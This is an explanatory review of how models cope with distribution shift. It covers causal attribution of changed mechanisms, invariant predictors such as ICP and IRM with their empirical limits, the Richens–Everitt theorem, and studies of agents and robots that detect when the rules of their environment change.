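A causal graph makes it possible to test each mechanism separately. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) combines the old and new records and adds a column marking each row's period. It then tests whether each variable still depends on the period after conditioning on its direct causes. If so, that variable's mechanism has changed.

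Suppose the breakdown service does this after the new battery arrives:

| | Old records | New records | Has the mechanism changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries flat on freezing mornings | 20% | 5% | yes |
| Cars that start with a charged battery | 99% | 99% | no |
| Cars that start with a flat battery | 4% | 4% | no |

A service that looked only at the temperature and whether cars started would learn that 94% of cars now start on freezing mornings, up from 80%, but not whether the batteries or the starter motors had changed.

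In a large system, the tests would flag many mechanisms. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 100 unchanged mechanisms would produce about five false alarms. Budhathoki and colleagues also expect constant real changes in systems such as supply chains, where people keep updating the software. They therefore estimate how much each mechanism contributed to the change in a quantity of interest, such as average stock.

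### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to a model's errors. To estimate what the average error would be if only some of the mechanisms had changed, they give more weight to the old records that resemble the new ones in those respects. Because a mechanism's effect can depend on which others have already changed, they average it over every order in which the mechanisms could change. This average is called the mechanism's Shapley value, and the values for all the mechanisms add up to the total change in error.

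Suppose the hospital's population becomes sicker and the protective drug arrives at the same time:

| What has changed | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.086 |
| Sicker population only | 0.144 |
| Protective drug only | 0.074 |
| Both | 0.114 |

The sicker population adds 0.058 if it changes first and 0.040 if it changes second, an average of 0.049. The drug subtracts 0.012 if it changes first and 0.030 if it changes second, an average of 0.021. By this accounting, the sicker population caused the whole loss of accuracy and the drug reduced it, even though the drug is the only reason any prediction is wrong.

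The method is working correctly here, but squared error also measures how hard the outcomes are to predict. If the hospital instead measured the squared gap between predicted and true risk, the drug would account for 70% of the problem. The change in the population would account for the other 30%, because more patients now have a high marker and receive the wrong prediction.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data so that they would know at least one cause of the errors. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in squared error to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the increase shrank by 36.6%, a better result than retraining on the combined records from both regions.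 Age was therefore a real cause and worth correcting, but nobody knows how much each of the other causes contributed.

Estimates from small datasets can be very uncertain. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis, with the damaged areas marked by seven experts. When they trained a model on one expert's markings and tested it on another's, their method attributed an average loss of 7.4% to the markings and 1.6% to the images. When they switched to a different imaging center, it attributed 2.6% to the markings and 6.5% to the images. Both times, the method attributed more of the loss to the factor that had changed, but the spread around each average was larger than the average itself.

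In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) tried the approach at Amazon, where two of them had helped develop it. Month-to-month comparisons were too noisy, since a month has only about 30 daily figures, so they compared whole years. For one seller, the approach and a simpler accounting method gave nearly opposite answers about whether page views or the share of views that led to a sale had changed revenue. In simulations, the approach ranked the causes correctly when it had the correct graph, though it got the size of their contributions wrong, and it failed when the graph was wrong or incomplete.

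Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong sizes to the averaging, which includes impossible orders that put an effect before its cause. An alternative in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) is to change the mechanisms in causal order, starting furthest upstream. With eleven mechanisms, this also reduces the number of combinations of old and new mechanisms to estimate from 2,048 to 10. In the hospital example, the sicker population would add 0.058 with this method and the drug would subtract 0.030.

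### When the cause is not in the graph

Someone has to supply the causal graph, because ordinary records usually can't determine which graph is correct. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's error rises by exactly the same amount whether X causes Y and X has shifted, or Y causes X and Y has shifted. The correct attribution is different in each case, and choosing the right one requires knowing which variable causes the other.

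A correct graph of the recorded variables isn't enough either, because these methods can attribute a change only to mechanisms in the graph. In the hospital's graph, the marker affects heart attacks and nothing else does. Any of the following would appear as a changed mechanism for heart attacks:

- A protective drug arrives.
- Patients stop smoking, which the hospital doesn't record.
- Doctors adopt a stricter definition of a heart attack.

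In the smoking case, no effect on the heart has changed, but the hospital can't learn this from its records. Barboza and colleagues note that when a common cause is unobserved, observational data alone can't establish that a causal effect has stayed the same.

The outcomes may not even show that a new variable exists. If half of the high-marker patients take the protective drug, the records look the same as if all of them had a 25% risk, because each patient either has a heart attack or doesn't. The hospital could tell the difference only if another column, such as age or clinic, was related to who takes the drug. A search for affected groups, like the one by Singh and colleagues, might then detect the difference.

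Zhang and colleagues' method can't separate out the drug's effect even if the missing column is added afterwards. It reweights old records, so every value in the new records must also appear in the old ones, and no old record has a "yes" for the drug.

The date is often the most useful clue. If the evidence starts building up among patients tested after a particular month, staff can ask what else changed that month. The software upgrade in the Scottish screening service was found this way.

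### What regulators ask for

US guidance for banks, known as SR 11-7, calls for ongoing monitoring of models, including comparisons of their outputs with actual outcomes. This kind of check can detect the protective drug. The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring for high-risk systems. But Solozobov reviewed both in April 2026 and found that neither specified how to monitor a model while its outcomes are missing. The lender has this problem during its two-year wait and with the applicants it refuses.

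## Do models built on causes keep working after a change?

Monitoring is of little use to a lender during the two years before it learns whether its loans were repaid. A model that stayed correct when conditions changed would be better, and many researchers hope to build one by using only the outcome's causes as inputs.

The breakdown service shows why a model built on causes might keep working after a change. The new battery made the service's temperature-based predictor wrong, but a model that used only battery charge would not have needed updating.

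### The argument for invariant predictors

An invariant predictor is a model restricted to relations that held across several different environments, such as years, regions or hospitals. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out two conditions under which a model based on causes will go on working:

- The inputs include all of the outcome's direct causes.
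- The change leaves the outcome's own mechanism alone.

The joint distribution has one factor for each variable, and the outcome's factor is P(Y | direct causes of Y). A change to any other mechanism replaces a different factor and leaves this one the same. A model that has learned this factor therefore keeps predicting correctly, however large the change is. Pearl's surgery on equations relies on the same idea.

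If a change can push the inputs to any values, the predictor based on direct causes is also guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error. A predictor that relied on dim headlights could do much worse, since a change might make them as common with charged batteries as with flat ones. But the predictor based on direct causes can still be less accurate than another in ordinary cases.

The argument fails if the outcome's mechanism changes. Suppose carmakers introduce a starter motor that needs less power, and half of all cars with flat batteries now start. The model based on charge still predicts 4%. A new cause of the outcome can also make a model wrong. The new battery left this model accurate because it acted through charge, just as ivacaftor acted mainly through lung function and weight. The protective drug prevents heart attacks without affecting the marker, so it makes the hospital's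 model wrong even if the marker is a cause.

When the outcome's mechanism changes, the outcome's effects can be safer inputs than its causes. Suppose the hospital has lost its record of who had a heart attack in the past five years. It could reconstruct the record from the old marker readings or from new ECGs, which are abnormal for everyone who has had a heart attack and for 5% of the others. These are the shares of patients who have had one:

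| | Before the protective drug | After |
|---|---|---|
| High marker | 40% | 10% |
| Abnormal ECG | 73% | 56% |
| Normal ECG | 0% | 0% |

Predictions from a model based on the marker are now four times too high for the high group. Predictions from a model based on the ECG are too high by less than a third, and they are still correct for every patient with a normal ECG.

### Invariant causal prediction

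In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen argued that if the direct causes make an invariant predictor, a search for invariance may reveal the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes records from several environments and tests, for every possible set of inputs, whether P(Y | those inputs) is the same in every environment. It reports only the inputs that belong to every set that passes.

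Suppose the breakdown service applies this to its freezing mornings, with the old and new batteries as the two environments:

| Inputs | Cars that start, old battery | Cars that start, new battery | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | no |
| Headlights | 20% if dim | 50% if dim | no |
| Charge | 99% if charged, 4% if flat | the same | yes |
| Charge and headlights | 99% if charged, 4% if flat | the same | yes |

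Charge is the only input that appears in both passing sets, so the method reports it as a cause. The headlights add no information once the charge is known.

If the method's assumptions hold and the tests use a 5% error rate, there is at most a 5% chance that it will select anything other than a direct cause. However, it often selects nothing. With data from two ordinary winters under the old battery, even the empty set would pass, so no input would belong to every passing set. If the starter motors had changed along with the batteries, no set would pass. The service could then tell that one of the assumptions was false, but only after it had outcomes from both environments.

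With 20 inputs, there are about a million sets to test. Images are harder still because their inputs are pixels, and a single pixel usually means nothing by itself.

### Invariant risk minimization and the coloured digits

Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to deal with such data. A neural network turns each image into features, and its final layer turns those features into an answer. IRM looks for features for which the same final layer works best in every training environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty grows if rescaling the network's output would reduce the error in any one environment.

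They tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the model had to tell whether a digit was below five. They gave 25% of the images the wrong label, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Then they assigned a colour, red or green, to each label and coloured the digits. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

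| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone, at best | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |

Ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour, while IRM produced one that relied mostly on shape. In this experiment, the shape determined the label (apart from the errors) and the label determined the colour. The change affected only how the colour was determined, so the conditions of the invariance argument held.

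The experiment was also very favourable to IRM, because the test reversed the relation between colour and label. In any environment where colour matched the label more than 75% of the time, a model using colour would have beaten the best possible model using shape.

In a 2020 theoretical paper, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that in a simple linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features. The digits had two environments and one misleading feature, but a hospital's records may contain thousands of misleading features. In the nonlinear case, they showed that a model can satisfy IRM's training objective almost perfectly and still behave like an ordinary model once the new environment differs enough from the training environments.

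### Intensive care from 2008 to 2019

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods help with changes over time. They used the records of 38,867 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, divided into four three-year periods. Four hours after a patient's admission, their neural networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis.

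Sepsis predictions suffered most. For a network trained on 2008 to 2010, the AUROC was up to 0.09 lower on later patients. Guo and colleagues worked out what this would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any risk above 10%:

| Training records | Patients | False alarms among 89 without sepsis | Missed among 11 with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
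| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, with an invariance method | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

The invariance method in the table trains the network to produce similar internal features in every period, and it also used data from 1,500 patients from 2017 to 2019 without their outcomes. The method made almost no difference. IRM and the other methods in the study did no better overall, with some slightly better than ordinary training on the same years and some slightly worse. When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods, the best settings gave the invariance penalty hardly any weight, and increasing that weight did not help.

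Adding data from 2011 to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, though part of this gain may have come from having more records. The study did not investigate why sepsis became harder to predict, so it can't show which condition of the invariance argument failed.

More generally, an invariance method can fail after a change because it assumes that relations that stayed the same throughout the training periods will continue to do so. This is a weaker assumption than an ordinary predictor's, which is that P(Y|X) will stay the same. But it is still a blanket frame axiom, and a relation that held from 2008 to 2016 can break in 2017.

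### Do causes transfer better than everything?

IRM might fail because it doesn't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causes themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, and used published research to sort the inputs. For the task of predicting who has diabetes, the groups included:

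- **Causal:** education, sex, marital status and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal:** all of those, plus inputs such as obesity and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change because of it.
- **Anti-causal:** effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

They trained about 42,000 models, some on all the inputs and others on only one of these groups. If the causal argument applied, the models based on causes should have lost less accuracy than the others in a new domain.

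The models based on causes did not outperform the models that used every input, which were the most accurate in both the old and new domains in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, the models that used every input also lost significantly less accuracy in the move to the new domain. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and they did so by predicting the more common outcome for nearly every patient.

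Adding the anti-causal inputs to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such inputs. Still, models using only these inputs did no better in the old domain than always giving the same answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

The automatic methods did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned causes for only one of six tasks. IRM and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Another causal search algorithm classified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is much more likely an effect.

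The only clear exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Removing the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. But that skill certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so the improvement came from dropping a cause.

These results do not refute the invariance argument, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. The argument applies only when the inputs include all the direct causes. Their strict selection for predicting deaths in hospital had 5 inputs out of 7,491, and their arguably causal selection had 1,445 but may still have left out some direct causes. In their simulations, models based on causes did best only after a strong shift, as one would expect from the coloured digits. But the study is strong evidence that choosing causes is not good practical advice for tables like these.

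Nastl and Hardt's study is weaker evidence about new drugs and devices. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups, and moving from one group to another doesn't introduce a new cause. Nastl and Hardt cite earlier research on two tasks where causal methods may help, one of which is predicting deaths after a hospital changes its record system.

They suggest an explanation for their main result. If the domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, which is called an input shift, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. The more inputs a model has, the more likely it is that a difference between domains is an input shift.

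### Missing columns and hidden causes

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), first known as WhyShift, examines which changes occur in practice. It covers 172 pairs of old and new distributions from eight tabular datasets, and 45 training methods in 90,000 configurations. Changes in P(Y|X) were the most common, although most research has been about input shifts. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

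An earlier version of the study attributed about 80% of the large accuracy losses mainly to a change in P(Y|X). But in its one comparison across time, from 2010 to 2017, such a change accounted for only 13% of the loss. So the 80% figure may not apply to a model that is used in the same place for years.

A change in P(Y|X) can also come from a variable that the model lacks. In one of the study's cases, adding a column for how well people speak English cut the loss of accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. The outcome may have been determined in much the same way in both places, but the share of people who spoke English well differed.

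*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) offers another way to supply missing information. A language model encodes each row of a table, and can include a written description of the place the row comes from. Someone who knows that a place is unusual can say so in the description, which the breakdown service's predictor didn't allow. The paper also warns that when P(Y|X) changes, the old data may reveal little about the new relation.

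Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden common causes explain Nastl and Hardt's results. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states and the table has no column for them, the relation between income and food stamps will differ too. Inputs that are not causes can then help by standing in for the hidden variable.

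The smoking example shows how. Among patients with a high marker, the risk of a heart attack is 60% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, and the hospital doesn't record who smokes. Suppose it does record stained teeth, which 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have. Stained teeth don't cause heart attacks. Now the share of patients who smoke falls from 20% to 10%:

| Patients with a high marker | Risk learned from old records | True risk now | Error |
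|---|---|---|---|
| All, if the model ignores teeth | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| With stained teeth | 56% | 52% | 4 points |
| Without stained teeth | 24% | 22% | 2 points |

Adding a column for stained teeth makes the model more robust, even though stained teeth have no effect on the heart. The column helps only because stained teeth are still as good a sign of smoking as before, and a new tooth whitener could make them a less reliable one.

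Reddy and colleagues also compared the groups of inputs on eight datasets, averaging over several settings for each method. The table gives accuracy in new domains:

| | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

The strict selection of causes again performed worst. But the neural network did slightly better without the inputs that were clearly not causes, so the advantage of using all inputs is less consistent than in Nastl and Hardt's study.

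Hidden common causes are a plausible explanation, though the evidence for them is indirect. Reddy and colleagues infer them because P(X), P(Y) and the relations between X and Y all differ across domains. Changes in both the inputs and the mechanism that produces the outcome could create the same pattern.

### Using a few outcomes from the new environment

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinary ones. Researchers usually can't tell from the available data which inputs are invariant. Even when they can, a model restricted to those inputs may predict poorly in the new environment.

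Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The model is then used on a population with different skin tones, where one of the symptoms looks different. Nobody knows whether the other symptom does too. The cautious choice is to use only the causes, but if the other symptom is unaffected, a model that includes it will be more accurate.

A few outcomes from the new population may settle the question. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, even the best method needs a number of new cases proportional to 1/Δ to choose reliably between such candidates, where Δ is the difference between their average squared errors. If Δ is 0.01, that is on the order of 100 cases, ignoring constants that depend on the problem. The obvious method, testing each candidate on the new cases and keeping the best, may need a number proportional to 1/Δ², or about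 10,000.

Large changes to the mechanisms tend to produce large differences between the candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large change, when the hospital needs only a few new outcomes to see which candidate to keep. After a small change, the candidates are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does less harm. The hospital has to wait for some outcomes in either case.

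### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. The tests on real data seem to show that a model can handle change without learning about causes, but the proof sets a limit on this.

Suppose an agent at the breakdown service decides each freezing morning whether to keep a mechanic on call for a customer. The mechanic costs $10, and a car that fails with no mechanic on call costs $100. The best decision is to pay for the mechanic whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. Now suppose the agent always makes the best decision after someone describes a change to it. An outsider who knows only the costs can recover the mechanism for starting from the agent's decisions:

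- The outsider tells the agent that every battery is flat, but that a certain share of the cars will start regardless. The agent stops paying for a mechanic when this share passes 89.6%. At that point the other 10.4% of cars produce a 10% risk of failure, so a car with a flat battery must fail 0.1/0.104 = 96% of the time.
- The outsider then says that a certain share of the batteries are charged and the rest are flat. The agent switches when this share passes 90.5%. The flat 9.5% contribute 0.095 × 0.96, or 9.1 percentage points of risk. The charged ones must contribute the remaining 0.9 points, which makes their failure rate 1%.

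Both failure rates match the service's records. The proof of the theorem works similarly, by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

The exact form of the theorem concerns an agent that makes the best possible decision under every change in the set. Its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects how well a decision turns out, including those the agent can't observe. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the results vary but never their average.

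A second version allows for mistakes, measured by regret, which is how much worse the agent's decisions are, on average, than the best possible ones. If the regret is small, the recovered probabilities are approximately right, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and the graph may miss weak causal links. Conversely, given an approximately correct causal model and a description of the change, one can work out decisions with low regret.

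The theorem has several conditions:

- **The changes are local interventions on a fixed set of variables.** A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as making every battery flat or adding two degrees to every temperature. The agent must cope with every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them. The set of variables has to include all common causes, and it can't grow, so the theorem doesn't cover a drug that acts through a variable outside it.
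- **The agent's decisions don't affect the environment.** Having a mechanic on call doesn't change whether the car starts. A sepsis alert that leads to treatment does change the outcome. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorem to such cases.
- **The best decision depends on the environment.** If it were always best to have a mechanic on call, the agent could do that without knowing anything about batteries.
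- **There is a policy for each specified change.** A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes. In the main setting, the agent is told which change has occurred and can't retrain.

The theorem is compatible with what Nastl and Hardt found. Their models were tested only across existing domains, whereas the theorem assumes an agent that makes good decisions under every local intervention, however extreme. The theorem shows that such an agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent stores one in any recognizable form.

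The new battery is one of the changes the theorem covers. On freezing mornings, it has the same effect as charging each battery with a probability of 75%, which leaves 5% flat instead of 20%. The risk of failure falls from 20% to about 6%, so the agent should no longer pay for a mechanic. An agent that has learned the causal model will stop paying as soon as it is told about the new battery.

Richens and Everitt add that the theorem also applies to agents that aren't told about the change. An agent that manages without a description of the change would do just as well if it received one and ignored it. But often no such agent can exist. Suppose the agent in this example observes only the temperature. A freezing morning looks the same with either battery, so the agent has to follow the same policy with both. If it always pays for a mechanic, it wastes an average of $4.25 a morning with the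 new batteries. If it never pays, it loses an extra $10 a morning with the old ones. Even if it chooses at random with the best possible odds, it loses about $3 a morning in at least one of the two cases.

The theorem therefore covers adapting to a change but not noticing one. An agent with a perfect causal model of batteries and starter motors could keep paying for mechanics because nothing it observes shows that the batteries are new.

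## Can agents notice that the rules of their world have changed?

Suppose the breakdown service's agent sees both the temperature and whether each customer's car starts. On freezing mornings, 20% of cars fail with the old batteries and about 6% with the new ones. Each freezing morning gives an average of 0.083 nats of evidence for the change, so evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 56 such mornings. The owners of a fixed predictor could run the same test, but an agent can act, so it doesn't have to wait for the weather. It could leave about 50 batteries in a cold room overnight and count the flat ones in the morning.

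An agent can also predict what its own action will do and check the prediction, often within a second. If the prediction is wrong, the agent can try another action to find out why. Glymour relied on this when he argued that an android would eventually discover that its closed-world assumption was false.

### A robot that checks its forecasts

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes robots that check whether the rules of their world have changed. Each robot has a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe and how much reward it will get after given actions. As the robot moves, the world model forecasts the next 15 steps, and the program compares the forecast with what happened. If the average error in either the observations or the reward is more than three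 standard deviations from its running average, the robot starts retraining on only the data from after the change.

| Robot | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Back on its feet within two minutes of simulated time |
| Simulated four-legged robot | Motors in one hind leg cut to a third of their speed | Walking steadily after about four minutes |
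| Real model car | Moved from a simulator to a real track | Driving steadily after about eight minutes |
| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Driving slightly slower to avoid slipping |

The car takes 20 steps a second, so it can check a 15-step forecast after 0.75 seconds, without anyone labeling data. Retraining doesn't always work, though. One run with the four-legged robot never stabilized, and the program ended it.

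The socks were the hardest change to see in the forecasts. The car's reward fell by about 20% because it sometimes spun out in corners, but the average observation error hardly moved. The error for how fast the car was turning did jump, but averaging it with the errors for other variables hid this. If a robot tracks 20 variables with similar errors and one error triples, the average rises by only 10%.

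All four changes were sudden. If a joint wore out over months, the running average might rise along with the errors, so no alarm would go off. The car might also fail to detect a change back. Once it had learned to drive slowly enough not to slip, it would hardly slip at that speed even if someone took the socks off. The lender that refuses risky applicants has the same problem.

### A rule that changes halfway through

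A forecast error shows that something is wrong, but the agent still has to work out the new rule. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* with a "blicket detector", a machine used in experiments with young children, which lights up when the right objects are on it. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text version with five objects. At first the machine lights up only if objects A and B are both on it. After a few successes, the rule changes without warning. The agent has 75 actions to work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them or just one.

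The study compared three versions of the agent. The first had only the task description. The second also had a four-stage plan, from testing single objects to verifying an answer. The third had the plan and a monitor, a smaller language model that rated from 0 to 10 whether a rule the agent had found had worked and then stopped working. If the rating reached 6, the program added a stage for investigating a changed rule and notified the agent.

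When the new rule was easy (C alone lights the machine), the bare model gave the right answer in 87% of 110 trials, the version with a plan in 77%, and the version with both in 89%. The monitor therefore made up for a weakness of the plan but added little to the bare model. The difference was larger when the new rule required C, D and E together. Each version had 50 trials:

| | Bare model | With plan | With plan and monitor |
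|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Never lit the machine under the new rule (wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Lit it under the new rule, correct answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Lit it under the new rule, wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |

No agent that lit the machine under the new rule gave the old answer. The bare model's eight wrong answers in this group all named all five objects, so it had noticed the change but failed to narrow down the new rule. The plan prevented most of these errors. But it also led more agents to trigger the change and then give the old answer without lighting the machine under the new rule. The monitor prevented most of those errors.

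Alderete and colleagues assume that the agents in the second row had seen no sign of the new rule. But the researchers sorted trials by how often the machine lit up, so some of these agents may have seen A and B fail and answered anyway. That would explain how a monitor that checks for contradictions could help them.

The monitor's positive predictive value, meaning here the share of alarms followed by a correct answer, was between 90.5% and 100% across five sets of trials (132 of 136 alarms in total). It does not measure false alarms, because in the other four cases the rule had changed but the agent failed to find the new one in time. Alderete and colleagues also report that every correct answer after a change followed an alarm, and conclude that the alarm is necessary for adapting. That finding leaves out the trials that ended in a wrong answer, where one would expect to find any changes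 the monitor missed. The bare model also often adapted without an alarm.

This machine was also unusually easy to monitor because it always followed its rule. A single failure of A and B proved that the rule had changed. If A and B work only 70% of the time, each failure multiplies the odds that they have stopped working altogether by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so it takes four failures in a row to get evidence of 100 to 1. In a separate test with a noisy machine like this, whose rule stayed the same, all three versions were right in 73% to 77% of trials. Adding a monitor for noise did not improve accuracy, although it raised an alarm in 77% of the noisy trials.

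The designers had written a monitor for each kind of surprise they planned to test, including one for a machine that depended on the order of the objects. Another kind of change might trigger none of these monitors, or only the general alarm for an agent that makes no progress.

### Games that come without instructions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent must learn by playing what its actions do and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state.

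TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that its successor was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, which the table combines with the September scores:

| | Standard setup | Setup that preserves earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
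| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to. Preserving its earlier reasoning makes a large difference, and the software around a model can matter as much as the model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it in a larger agent system. Memory should matter even more for noticing a change, since an agent can't tell that a rule has stopped working without some record that it once worked.

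These scores are strong evidence that an agent can learn new rules quickly once it knows it has to, but weaker evidence that it would notice a change in rules it already trusts. A player starting an unfamiliar game knows it doesn't know the rules, whereas the breakdown service's agent has ten winters of records that support the old ones.

### Good forecasts without the mechanics

An agent can forecast accurately without having learned the mechanism behind what it sees. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits and then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but when they used it to predict the forces on the planets, the results fitted a nonsensical law instead of Newton's.

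*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the reason in the model's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from limited data. The title refers to Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton, who explained them with a force.

An agent can notice that its world has changed without understanding the mechanism behind the change. Suppose a star suddenly loses half its mass. Newton's laws imply that a planet in a circular orbit will escape. A model that had learned only the shapes of orbits would predict another lap, and it could detect its mistake as soon as the planet left the expected path. But it could not have predicted the escape from the star's loss of mass, and it would have to learn the new motion from fresh data.

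### Training on random moves

Ordinary records often contain too little information to separate a mechanism from the habits of whoever was acting. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves. In the records, both cars move when the light turns green, so the model can't identify the light as the cause.

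Their remedy was to replace some of the expert players' moves with random ones before training a world model. They tried this in three simulated cooperative games, including one where players must open a red door and then a blue one, and tested the trained models on players who behaved very differently from the experts. More random moves in the training data reduced prediction error, by up to a factor of 100 in one game. Adding demonstrations without more randomness helped much less.

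Some models also received a causal graph that an algorithm had inferred from the data. Across 1,240 trained models, the graph's quality made no difference to accuracy with unfamiliar players when the share of random moves was the same. The graph helped when players could see only part of the game or when the layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than no graph.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested games with altered rules. In a version of tic-tac-toe where players could move out of turn, models trained with random moves predicted the next position better than models whose data covered the same fraction of the game without them. From seven altered versions of the cooperative games, they conclude that a model transfers well if the underlying mechanisms stay the same and the training data are not too random. (They also report no loss of accuracy in a game with reversed dynamics, which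 is hard to reconcile with the first condition.)

These tests measure how accurate a world model's predictions remain, but not whether an agent would notice that they had failed. The training data also limit which causes a model can find. When a door opened three steps after a player pressed a switch, an algorithm that looked back fewer than three steps never found the connection.

### Causal models for language agents

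Similarly, a customer service agent may have seen many payments followed by shipments in its records, yet wrongly predict what will happen if it changes a payment itself. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give an agent a graph of which parts of a system affect which others. Their program, Causal Compose, builds the graph by recording what happens in one part after the agent acts on another. Before each action, Causal Compose checks the prerequisites and predicts the effects, then compares the prediction with the result afterwards.

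The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed. The sequence model learns only which events tend to follow which.

| | No world model | Sequence model | True causal graph | Causal Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 41.79% | 37.31% | 42.54% | 49.55% |
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 38.10% | 33.33% | 52.38% | 54.86% |
| Airline service (τ-bench) | 18.19% | 33.33% | 23.81% | 39.05% |

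The sequence model did worse than no world model on two of the three sets of tasks. The true causal graph was not enough by itself, because the agent, like Dennett's first robot, did not always use the relevant fact it had. In a smaller test on τ-bench, highlighting the agent's current goal raised its success rate with the same true graph from 45% to 75%.

Song and Cai describe most of these results as targeted diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings. They also did not change the rules during a task. Comparing each prediction with its result could reveal such a change. But their formal rule for building the graph keeps every link the program has detected at least once, so a link that stopped working would stay in the graph.

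### Treating the change as something to infer

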